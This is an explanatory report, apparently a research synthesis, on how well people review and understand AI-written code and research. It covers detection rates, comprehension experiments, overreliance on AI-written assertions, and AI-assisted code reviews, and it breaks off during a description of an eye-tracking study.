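# How Well Do People Understand and Review Code and Research Produced by AI?

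## How code and research are checked, and ways checking can get worse

Software teams and scientific journals both rely on people to read new work before others depend on it. In code review, a developer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program and comments on it. In peer review, experts in the field read a manuscript and advise an editor whether to publish it. Both practices developed when people wrote the work, usually more slowly than a colleague could read it. AI systems now write much of the new code at several companies and a growing share of research, and in most organizations people still do the checking. Whether that checking has become worse depends on how well it worked before and on what "worse" means.

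### From author to merged code, and from manuscript to paper

A software team keeps its program in a codebase, a shared store of files with a record of every past version. To change the program, a developer edits a copy and submits the differences as a pull request, a proposed change that others can review before it is merged, or accepted into the codebase. A tool or the author picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers comment on particular lines, the author replies or revises, and the reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*).

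Programs check the change as well. Google requires review of every change, and *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that developers there see the results of automatic code analyzers before any reviewer does. Automated tests then run parts of the program and compare the results with the expected ones. If a test fails, the developer has to override it explicitly to go on. Some faults show up only after the merge, and a developer can then revert the change, which undoes it in the shared code. If a fault makes running software fail for its users, engineers call the failure an incident.

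Modern code review is light by historical standards. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal inspection process with six stages, centered on a meeting. It could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), a paper in favor of abolishing human inspection. Sadowski and colleagues studied nine million changes made at Google from 2014 to 2016 and found that the median change was 24 lines long, had one reviewer and waited under four hours. Developers there spent about three hours a week reviewing. At Microsoft, developers spent six hours a week reviewing and the median wait for all approvals was about a day, according to *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015).

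Research papers are checked more slowly than code. An editor at a journal or conference sends the manuscript to a few experts, who report on its validity, quality and originality. The editor then accepts it, rejects it or asks for revisions. Reviewers mostly work from the text and seldom rerun the experiments, and few fields have anything comparable to software's automated tests. After publication, a journal can print a correction or retract the paper, which is the closest equivalent to reverting a code change.

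### Finding defects and spreading understanding

Developers most often say they review code to find defects. In a survey of 873 Microsoft programmers, reported by Bacchelli and Bird in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, 44% ranked this reason first, while 39% ranked first improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability. In interviews, nearly all the developers also mentioned learning. Someone who reads a colleague's change finds out what the program now does and why, and can repair it when the colleague is away. An early Google employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was originally to make developers write code that others could understand, and that it also ensured that more than one person knew each piece of code.

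Finding defects and learning from review depend on each other. In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mostly deeper. Czerwonka and colleagues found that code authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it. A team that stops learning from its reviews should therefore expect to get worse at finding defects, though with a delay. Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to do their work. Several experiments have tried to measure it. In Newman and colleagues' survey of 322 developers at a large multinational software company, 50% agreed and 28% disagreed that review had become less valuable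 for learning new coding approaches since AI began writing code.

### What human reviewers caught before AI

A reviewer's detection rate is the share of defects they find, so measuring it requires knowing how many defects the code contains. That number is never known for real codebases, so researchers plant defects themselves. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 issues into twelve small programs and recruited 29 developers to review them. The issues ranged from wrong logic to duplicated code and comments that contradicted the program. Developers working without AI help found a median of 50% of the issues. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 participants a five-file change with two planted bugs, without telling them about the bugs. Fifty-two participants found one bug and 50 found the other; each count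 includes the 26 people who found both. Thirty found neither.

Half is therefore a fair baseline for one person reading a short, unfamiliar change. A colleague who knows the code may well do better, and a reviewer tired from a long queue of changes may do worse.

In a trial described in *Keep calm and carry on*, researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent them to peer reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, and on average they spotted between 2.6 and 3 of the nine errors, about a third. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that in several experiments of this type, no reviewer found every error and some found none. Cochrane concluded from its review of ten studies that training reviewers may help slightly.

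Most code review comments are not about defects. Bacchelli and Bird classified 570 review comments at Microsoft and found that 14% were about defects, nearly all of them small logic errors, while 29% suggested improvements to working code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that 15% of comments pointed to possible defects and at least half concerned long-term maintainability. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 Google engineers about a recent change they had made, two said that reviewers' comments had found a bug. These figures don't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch, because if most changes have no defects, even a perfect reviewer would rarely report one.

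Reviews tend to be less effective on larger changes, though the evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The usual advice to keep reviews under 200 to 400 lines goes back to 2,500 reviews at Cisco, where reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a review passed 200 lines, according to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The company that sold Cisco the review software did the analysis, and defects found per line may fall only because long changes contain more routine code. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* classified 1.5 million review comments at Microsoft and found that the share useful to the change's author shrank as the number of files grew, but Czerwonka and colleagues could see the decline only from about 20 files upward.

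Controlled experiments on changes of ordinary size give mixed results. Fregnan and colleagues varied which file came first in a change. When the file with an unhandled boundary case came first, 61% of participants found the bug, compared with 36% when it came last. For the other bug, a missing statement that let the program run on into the wrong branch, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) reports an experiment in which reviewers found no more defects when mixed changes were split into smaller, self-contained ones. Those changes were of average size, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with very large ones. Very large changes could plausibly make review worse, because a bug whose evidence lies in several files is hard to see for anyone who cannot keep them all in mind. *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026) cites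 studies in which large or multi-file changes often exceed a reviewer's working memory.

Workload may matter as well. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. The chance of catching it was lower when the change touched more directories and when the reviewer had done more reviews in total, and higher when the review took longer. (Dividing 516 by the total would not give a detection rate, because the researchers assembled the two groups separately.)

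It is harder to establish whether any of this affects users. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reran an influential analysis of Qt, a software toolkit, and extended it to Google's Chrome browser. They counted rushed reviews (faster than 200 lines an hour), changes that only the author had approved, and changes that nobody discussed. Statistical models without these measures explained the bugs found after release as well as models with them, or better. The number of earlier bugs and the size of the component contributed most to the models' explanatory power. Chrome required review of every change, so its data can show how more thorough review compares with less thorough review, but not what happens without any. Still, a fall in review time or discussion after a company adopts AI does not prove that more bugs reached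 users.

### Four meanings of "worse", and a simple model

Checking can get worse in several ways, and a team can get worse in one while improving in another. Reviewers may find a smaller share of the defects in what they read, which is a lower detection rate, or spend less time on each change. Coverage, the share of changes that a person reviews at all, may fall. The number of escaped defects, which pass every check and end up in merged code or a published paper, may also rise.

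How much code people review depends partly on policy. Newman and colleagues cite StrongDM, a software company whose instructions to its coding agents (AI systems that write, run and edit code over many steps) forbid human review, and Debian, a volunteer-built operating system whose guidelines require it for every pull request. Review is also hard to observe. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from popular open-source projects, years before coding agents, and only about 12% had a review comment from a person. People surely read some of the others without commenting.

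A short formula ties the quantities together:

escaped defects = N × d × (1 − c × h)

Suppose N changes contain an average of d defects each, or N × d defects in total. If people read a share c of the changes (the coverage) and find a share h of the defects in those changes (the detection rate), they catch a share c × h of all the defects and miss the rest.

If a team produces 100 code changes containing 10 defects, and reviewers read every change and catch 60% of the defects, 4 escape. If output then doubles while the reviewers' hours stay the same, they can read only half of the 200 changes. Of the 20 defects, 10 are in changes that nobody reads and reviewers miss 4 of the other 10, so 14 escape. If automated checks, such as tests or the AI reviewers that some laboratories now run on their own code, remove half the defects before anyone reads the changes, 7 escape. The rate of escaped defects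 has then fallen from 4 to 3.5 per 100 changes, but users meet more bugs because the total has risen from 4 to 7.

| Case | N | d | c | h | Escaped | Per 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers read everything | 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Output doubles, half goes unread | 200 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 14 | 7 |
| Automated checks first remove half the defects | 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 7 | 3.5 |
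| The checks remove the easier half | 200 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Reviewers skim everything, with no automated checks | 200 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.3 | 14 | 7 |

With output doubled, getting back to 4 escaped defects would take automated checks that remove about 71% of defects, or the checks that remove 50% plus a person reading every change again.

Time per change does not appear in the formula because it affects the result through h. If the reviewers open all 200 changes in the same number of hours, each change gets half the time. If that halves the detection rate, 14 defects escape, as many as when half the changes went unread, but the team can now report full coverage.

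The model's simplifications affect its results. It assumes that unread changes are as risky as the ones people read, but a sensible team would choose to read the riskier ones. If 16 of the 20 defects lay in the half that reviewers chose to read, about 10 would escape instead of 14. The model also keeps h fixed when automated checks are added, although such checks probably catch the easy defects first. If h fell to 0.4 on the harder defects that remain, the gain per change would disappear. The model also counts a misspelled label and a data leak as one defect each, and it leaves out the spread of understanding.

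### Watching a machine that is usually right

The detection rate can also fall because the reviewer trusts the author too much. Overreliance means accepting AI output that one should have rejected, a concern that predates AI-written code. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves the human operator to watch for rare failures, which people do badly, while the skills needed to step in fade from disuse. A 1997 review by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley linked overreliance to poor monitoring, which gets worse when a machine has been consistently reliable. In the formula, a better machine lowers d and may also lower h.

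Programmers who do not understand a system cannot get far in changing it by hand, so the work tests their understanding. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that people who approve an AI-written change that has already passed its automated tests do not have their understanding tested in this way. The paper distinguishes errors of commission, where a person accepts a wrong suggestion, from errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem the machine did not flag.

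Tufano and colleagues found something close to the latter. In one part of their experiment, developers started from a review that GPT-4 had written, which on average listed 42% of the planted issues. Their finished reviews were longer than unaided reviews and took no less time, but they identified a median of 50% of the planted issues, the same as the unaided reviews. Their comments clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had already marked. If the developers had searched as they did alone and added GPT-4's findings, and if the two had missed different issues, the combined figure would have been nearer 70%.

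## Experiments on how well developers understand code an AI wrote

Reviewers give more useful comments on code they know, so the detection rate probably depends partly on comprehension, meaning how well a person can infer what code does and why. Researchers have run comprehension experiments for decades, but they usually gave participants code that somebody else had written and assumed that programmers understood their own. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, checked a survey of 95 such experiments and found none that tested people on code they had produced themselves. Whether developers understand their own code matters more now that they can submit a working program after writing little of it.

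### Searching for planted errors

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig analyzed the work of 35 students, academics and professional developers who knew Java. Each participant read three short problems: removing the last line break from a text, turning a percentage into a grade, and calculating an invoice. They solved one alone, solved another with an AI chat, and only read the description of the third. Participants revised their solutions until they passed an automated test suite.

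The researchers then planted mutations in the code by hand. These are small changes that leave a program able to run but make it misbehave, such as counting one step too far, reversing a condition or swapping a plus for a minus. The researchers put four in each solution a participant had produced and five in the program for the remaining problem, which the participant had never seen, so that nobody could rely on a fixed number. Participants searched all three programs for the mutations without tools or outside help. Until then, the researchers had told them that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that they would not memorize their code.

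| Code | Planted errors found | Average search time | Estimated seconds per error found | Wrong lines among those marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 | 2.4% |
| Written with AI chat | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 | 3.4% |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 | 12.7% |

Participants searched their self-written code 20% faster than their AI-assisted code and found 11% more errors in it (124 of 140 against 112 of 140, across 35 people). The statistical test compared time per error found, which combines speed and success. All three pairwise differences are significant, but the one between self-written and AI-assisted code only narrowly (p = 0.043). The data are consistent with self-written code saving anywhere from 1% to 38% of the time per error.

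The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code is much wider. Participants evidently learned a lot about the AI-assisted code by writing prompts, judging the answers and fitting them into a program. Most reviewers lack that advantage because they first see a pull request after someone else has finished it, and so does a developer who gives a coding agent a task and looks only at the outcome. Participants found 67% of the errors in unseen code, compared with the 50% that developers found in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, but participants in this experiment knew that errors were present, and each program centered on a single method.

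Planting errors is a convenient way to test understanding because the task is the same whoever wrote the code, and marking the answers takes no judgment. However, people can find planted errors by remembering the original code. Participants said this was how they recognized 59% of the errors they found in self-written code, against 34% in AI-assisted code. Memory helps in this experiment because the researchers added errors to a correct program. When an AI makes the mistake itself, the error is there from the start, so remembering the code doesn't reveal it. The experiment may therefore overstate how much writing the code themselves helps developers catch errors that were always there.

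Participants had some sense of the difference. Before the search, 12 of 33 (36%) rated their understanding of the self-written solution higher than that of the AI-assisted one, 18 rated the two equally, and 3 rated the AI-assisted one higher. Each additional point on the five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per error. In interviews afterward, all participants agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own, and nine said that it usually feels like a stranger's code.

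Participants took about 14 and a half minutes to program with the AI and nearly 25 without it. Searching for errors then took them 30 seconds longer in the AI-assisted code, so their cognitive debt was tiny when measured in time. But they also missed 20% of the errors in that code, compared with 11.5% in code they wrote themselves, and in real software the effects of those errors would come later. They spent little of the time they saved on checking. Screen recordings showed 27 people running the test suite on AI-assisted code and 25 on self-written code, and ten participants admitted checking the generated code only superficially.

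Comprehension was worst among people who relied heavily on the AI and had low engagement. Oertel and colleagues measured reliance by the share of lines in the final program that came from the AI's answers. They treated engagement as lower when participants pasted more of the task description into their prompts instead of putting it in their own words. Heavy reliance and low engagement were each associated with slower searches, and people who combined them were slower than the two separate effects would predict. Participants who rated themselves more skilled with AI tools were also slower. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it covers only 35 people, so these results are better treated as hypotheses to test than as estimates.

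### Quizzes after working with an AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, instead tested what developers learn about an unfamiliar tool while using it. They gave 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with it. Half had a chat assistant that could see their code and produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on concepts, reading code and finding errors, without using AI.

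The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The often-quoted loss of 17% is this difference in percentage points, which is about a quarter of the other group's score. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suspect this is because the group without AI ran into more errors while working (a median of three, against one) and had to resolve them. Five participants in the German experiment similarly said they knew where to look because they had made the mistakes themselves.

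Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 | 65% |
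| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions did about as well as the group without AI, and in about the same time. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it did not notably change the score. But the groups are very small, and as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, participants chose their own way of working. The people who asked good conceptual questions may have been better learners to begin with.

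Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, came closer to isolating the effect of delegation because they assigned it at random. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used a coding agent that edited their files. The other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the game themselves. Both groups then answered questions about their own code, mostly without seeing it.

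Agent users produced more accurate games in less time than chatbot users, but answered fewer questions correctly (about two-thirds, compared with roughly 85%). When shown two equivalent snippets, agent users identified the one from their own program 59% of the time, and chatbot users 96%. On questions about what a piece of code was for, agent users scored 63% and chatbot users 86%. On questions about what would happen if a line changed, they scored 74% and 75%. Those questions are the most similar to reviewing a change, so the small gap is somewhat reassuring, although Balepur and colleagues suspect that the questions were too easy.

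Background knowledge predicted comprehension in both groups, but it did not predict the quality of the agent users' games. Novices with an agent submitted code as accurate as that of better-prepared students, so a manager or teacher judging by the finished product could not tell the novices from the better-prepared students.

Agent users' scores varied with how they used the tool, much as they did for Shen and Tamkin's participants. The nine of 27 who at some point translated the requirements into technical instructions averaged 74% on the questions, while those who pasted the requirements in averaged 65%. Seven people who approved the agent's edits file by file averaged 78%, and six who accepted edits by typing the next request averaged 62%. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, yet even they scored lower than the average chatbot user. This suggests that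 people learn less from reading changes than from writing them, at least with the tools in this study.

Developers who use AI may lose more understanding of why code was written a certain way than of where things are in it. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, an article in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarizes an experiment in which 69 people each did one task with AI and one without, then answered questions about the code. The median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. The difference was significant only for open questions, such as why the participant had built something in a particular way. On the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests, the median fell to 67%. Reviewers have to ask authors for reasons more often than for anything else, because reasons are seldom visible in the code.

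### Unfamiliar codebases

Results are less clear when participants work inside a larger program. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, had 15 graduate students add features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor. With Copilot, they finished the first part in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 automated tests instead of 4.2. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

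A sample of 15 could easily miss a moderate loss. Everyone also worked without AI first, so they already knew the application when Copilot became available, which should have raised their later scores and may have hidden some harm. Qiao and colleagues compared the better and worse halves of the group. The better half went straight from writing code to rereading it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the worse half. The worse half spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's answers, compared with 8% for the better half. It is unclear from the recordings whether rereading improved understanding or whether people who understood the code were more inclined to reread it.

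*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) used an even bigger program, a shop website with 234 files in the part that users see. Twenty-one students added a registration feature, some with ChatGPT and some with only ordinary web search. Then, without outside help, all of them added a login feature, which was similar enough for earlier learning to carry over. After each task they sketched the system's architecture and answered questions about details. According to Oertel and colleagues' summary, there was no major difference in comprehension between the two conditions.

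That average covered very different developers. Alakmeh and colleagues describe some who understood and made the changes themselves, some who worked out a plan but needed AI to carry it out, and "AI-steered" developers who were quick with ChatGPT and struggled without it. They derived these types from the same 21 people whose comprehension they then compared, so the types describe the group well but are not an independent test of whether relying on AI causes poor understanding.

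### Changing code that someone else wrote with AI

Software usually stays in use after its author stops working on it, so a team also needs to know whether AI-assisted code is harder for other developers to change. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echoes of AI* with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. First, some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. The researchers kept the solutions that passed the acceptance tests and randomly assigned them to new developers, who extended them without AI.

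The 75 developers in this later phase took about as long with either kind of code, and the quality of their results did not differ significantly. The study measured quality by test coverage and a score for structural problems from CodeScene, which sells the metric and employs Borg. A further analysis suggested slightly better scores when the original author was a habitual AI user.

The trial could have missed a moderate effect, because the later phase had 75 people instead of the planned 128, which left only a 57% chance that a medium-sized difference would reach significance. About half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers had to rely largely on estimated working times. Participants in the opening phase also chose whether to use AI, rather than being assigned at random. The group that used it included more Java beginners, which should have made its code look worse, but it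 did not. The result is decent evidence that the AI tools of late 2024 did not make small features much harder to extend. Borg and colleagues leave open whether larger amounts of generated code would be harder to extend.

Balepur and colleagues then had the students extend their own games using only the limited chatbot. Students who had used the agent earlier did no worse. The statistical model suggests that their weaker understanding of their code roughly offset the benefit of starting with a more complete version.

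### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to conflict in large part because they test different people's understanding. Oertel and colleagues compared how well the same developers understood a program they had written and one they had prompted an AI to write. Borg and colleagues tested people new to the code, who had to learn it from scratch regardless of who had written it. AI-assisted code can therefore be as readable as other code while the person who submitted it knows it less well than an author normally would. The team then has one fewer person who can explain the code to a reviewer or repair it quickly after an incident.

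Delegating work to an AI seems to affect understanding more than merely having access to one. Every experiment that looked at how people worked supports this, but in most of them participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Balepur and colleagues assigned participants at random, which supports a causal reading, at least for students and for questions about their own code. Broader studies of learning have similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised the later unaided test scores of 211 participants by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gains were concentrated among people who asked it to explain concepts, and those who used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, assistance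 lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

Several of Oertel and colleagues' participants saw little difference on such a small task and expected a larger one in bigger systems, but the two experiments with larger codebases found no clear average loss of understanding. One likely reason is that half an hour, or even two hours, is too short to learn a system of that size, with or without AI. Qiao and colleagues' students got only about half the questions right in either condition. The understanding most at risk may be the kind an engineer builds over months of changing the same system, and none of these experiments lasted longer than an afternoon.

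Finally, the AI systems were weak by current standards. Participants used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the coding assistants of 2024 and, in the German experiment, Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to run on the researchers' own hardware, with its reasoning mode switched off. Given only the task description, Qwen3-32B failed the grade problem on all ten trial attempts, so participants had to find out what was wrong and fix it. Oertel and colleagues think a better model could either reduce or improve understanding. People would have less to correct, and so would learn less, but the code might also match their expectations more closely and be easier to follow. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss than the chat assistant they tested, because agents require even less of the user. If they are right, developers who use today's agents understand the code they submit less well than the participants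 who found 80% of the planted errors, and some may find a share close to the 67% that people found in code they had never seen.

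## Experiments on whether people notice errors in AI output

Reviewers usually don't know whether the work contains errors, unlike people asked to find errors planted in a program, and AI models are good at producing work that looks right. Several experiments have put developers in the reviewer's position by giving them AI-written assertions, AI-written reviews, or ordinary code labeled as AI-written.

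### Judging AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that checks that a condition is true at some point in a program and stops the program with an error if it is not. Some researchers want AI models to write assertions alongside code, so that developers can review the short assertions instead of the whole program. This works only if developers can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this ability in 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers.

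The researchers used 26 short functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion about the function's result. An assertion counted as incorrect if it would raise an error for at least one correct result. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the assertions for an earlier study. Each participant judged ten assertions. For each one, they saw the function, which they could assume was correct, and a description of its purpose.

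One of the functions, has_close_elements, takes a list of numbers and a threshold. It returns True if any two of the numbers are closer together than the threshold. With the variables renamed for clarity, the paper's example of an AI-written assertion about it is:

```
assert not result or any(abs(a - b) < threshold
                         for a in numbers for b in numbers if a != b)
```

The assertion passes if either side of the "or" is true. If the function returned False, "not result" is true, so the assertion passes. If the function returned True, the right-hand side checks whether any two numbers are closer together than the threshold. The condition at the end is meant to keep the program from comparing a number with itself, but it compares values rather than positions in the list, so it also skips separate entries that are equal.

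For the list 1.0, 2.0, 2.0 and a threshold of 0.5, the right answer is True, because the two entries of 2.0 are zero apart. The assertion skips that pair, finds that all the other pairs are 1.0 apart, and raises an error although the function is correct. A developer who trusted the assertion might then break the function by changing it to ignore duplicates. The assertion is also incomplete, because a function that always returned False would pass it every time. For this function, 77% of the participants who saw the correct assertion accepted it, but only 18% of those who saw the incorrect one recognized that it was wrong.

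Across all the functions, participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as chance. Their average confidence stayed near 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not the assertion was correct and whether or not they judged it correctly. Spinellis had warned of a similar problem, citing research in which people overestimate their ability to explain how everyday devices work. Spinellis also expected junior programmers to be more at risk, but Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience, Python skill or use of AI tools predicted accuracy.

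Participants who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted one spent 97. Finding the fault may take more effort, or people who noticed something odd may have spent longer confirming it. Ten other developers, who talked through five of the functions aloud, gave some support to the second explanation. They judged an assertion incorrect in 29 cases and had worked out an input that broke it in 18 of them, but 14 of those 18 times they were confirming an existing suspicion. Of their 50 answers, 11 were wrong, and seven of those involved intuition.

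Results varied widely between functions. The gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect assertions was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, where 92% accepted the correct assertion but 10% caught the incorrect one, which again mishandled duplicates. For another function, match_parens, 82% rejected the incorrect assertion, but 82% also rejected the correct one. The researchers set out to study explanations and noticed the gap only during the analysis, so a new experiment should test for it directly. Participants did not judge human-written assertions, so the experiment cannot show that people are more likely to believe an AI's mistakes than a colleague's.

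### Explanations that do not help

AI models usually explain their code in plain language, and Kaufman and Murali predicted that explanations would help. They gave some participants an exact explanation of the assertion, others an explanation that was too strict, too loose or wrong in both directions, and the rest no explanation. Even exact explanations did not improve accuracy, though participants who read them took about 20 seconds longer than those who had none.

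Loose explanations, which leave out one of the assertion's conditions, did some harm. For the function that finds common elements, the loose explanation included the fact that the result is sorted but not that each element appears only once. Participants judged 54% of assertions correctly with a loose explanation, significantly worse than with an exact one, though this result is borderline (p = 0.037, with no correction for the number of comparisons). With no explanation they judged 63% correctly, and the difference from the loose condition could be chance. Yet participants were more confident with a loose explanation than with none (4.25 against 3.99), and it is bad for a reviewer to become more confident without becoming more accurate.

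### What an approval is worth

Suppose a developer behaves as these participants did on average and accepts 74% of correct assertions and 51% of incorrect ones. If a share p of the assertions is correct to begin with, then

share of accepted assertions that are correct = 0.74p / (0.74p + 0.51(1 − p))

| Correct before review | Correct among those accepted | Correct among those rejected |
|---|---|---|
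| 50% | 59% | 35% |
| 90% | 93% | 83% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 98% |

A developer's acceptance multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by 0.74/0.51, or about 1.45, whatever the odds were before. Out of 100 assertions of which 90 are correct, the developer accepts about 67 correct ones and 5 incorrect ones. The developer rejects about half of the incorrect assertions, but also 23 correct ones. If the developer rejected 90% of the incorrect assertions and still accepted 74% of the correct ones, the share of accepted assertions that are correct would rise from 93% to 98.5%.

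This assumes that the experiment's rates stay fixed, which they probably do not. Participants saw as many incorrect assertions as correct ones. Developers who see one error in a hundred would probably come to accept more assertions, both correct and incorrect. This is consistent with the link Parasuraman and Riley drew between reliable machines and poor monitoring. A better model's errors may also be harder to notice, which would lower the detection rate even for developers who stayed alert.

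### Starting from an AI's review

Reviewers can also start from an AI system's review of a code change. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers who started from a GPT-4 review found the same median share of the planted issues as those who worked alone. They reported more problems in total, an average of 11.8 compared with 7.7, partly because they kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised.

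To find out whether the extra problems mattered, Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional ones people found by themselves 1.8, and the additional ones from GPT-4 1.6. In one typical comment, GPT-4 approved of a method's logic and suggested adding notes to explain it. But it missed the error in a function that converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16. The AI's review therefore increased the number of minor problems developers reported, but not the number of serious ones.

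Using AI did not save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes without AI and 56 minutes with it, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Reviewers' confidence did not change.

A third group shows what might happen with a much better AI. The researchers wrote a review listing every planted issue, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants it was automatically generated. Developers kept nearly all of its comments and so reported nearly all of the issues, but they still took 57 minutes on average because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. This condition is probably more relevant now. GPT-4 listed 42% of the planted issues in 2024, whereas in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), the best AI reviewer working alone found 72% of a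 different set of bugs. The researchers' review contained no false comments, though, so the experiment cannot show how readily developers would accept one.

Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers submit their own comments before they see the AI's review, so that it does not influence where they look for problems. They did not test this order, and developers may not like it. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers generally preferred getting the AI's review up front to asking for help on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

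Evidence from companies on whether AI saves time in code review is mixed. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a randomized comparison of over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes a company where pull requests took longer to close after it introduced an AI reviewer, perhaps because authors were fixing what the AI had pointed out. A shorter review is an improvement only if reviewers still catch as large a share of errors, and review times don't measure that.

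### Labels, complexity and eye movements

Reviewers might treat work differently merely because they believe an AI wrote it. Researchers test this by showing identical code under different labels. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and accepted or rejected a proposed revision to it. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether the revision was labeled as human or AI, and some of the revisions were wrong. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

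None of these experiments on AI output varied the size of the change, which is different from its complexity. Experiments from before coding agents gave mixed results on the effect of size.

The largest label experiment measured opinions of the code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. A short message with each piece gave the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use changed ratings of the author's competence by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance, and did not detectably change ratings of the code. Engineers did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they were told a junior developer had written it.

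Earlier studies had found that reviewers penalize authors for using AI. By Butler and colleagues' account, a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company found that reviewers rated authors who used AI as 9% less competent. This bias came mainly from reviewers who did not use AI themselves, while those who did showed almost no bias. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants used AI to write code, so the penalty may disappear as reviewers get used to AI. That would be fairer to authors, but Butler and colleagues did not report whether reviewers found more or fewer bugs, even though three of the four pieces of code contained planted ones.

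*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all of the original code before ChatGPT existed, but the researchers labeled some passages as the output of an invented AI tool and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a given passage with the label, and others saw it without.

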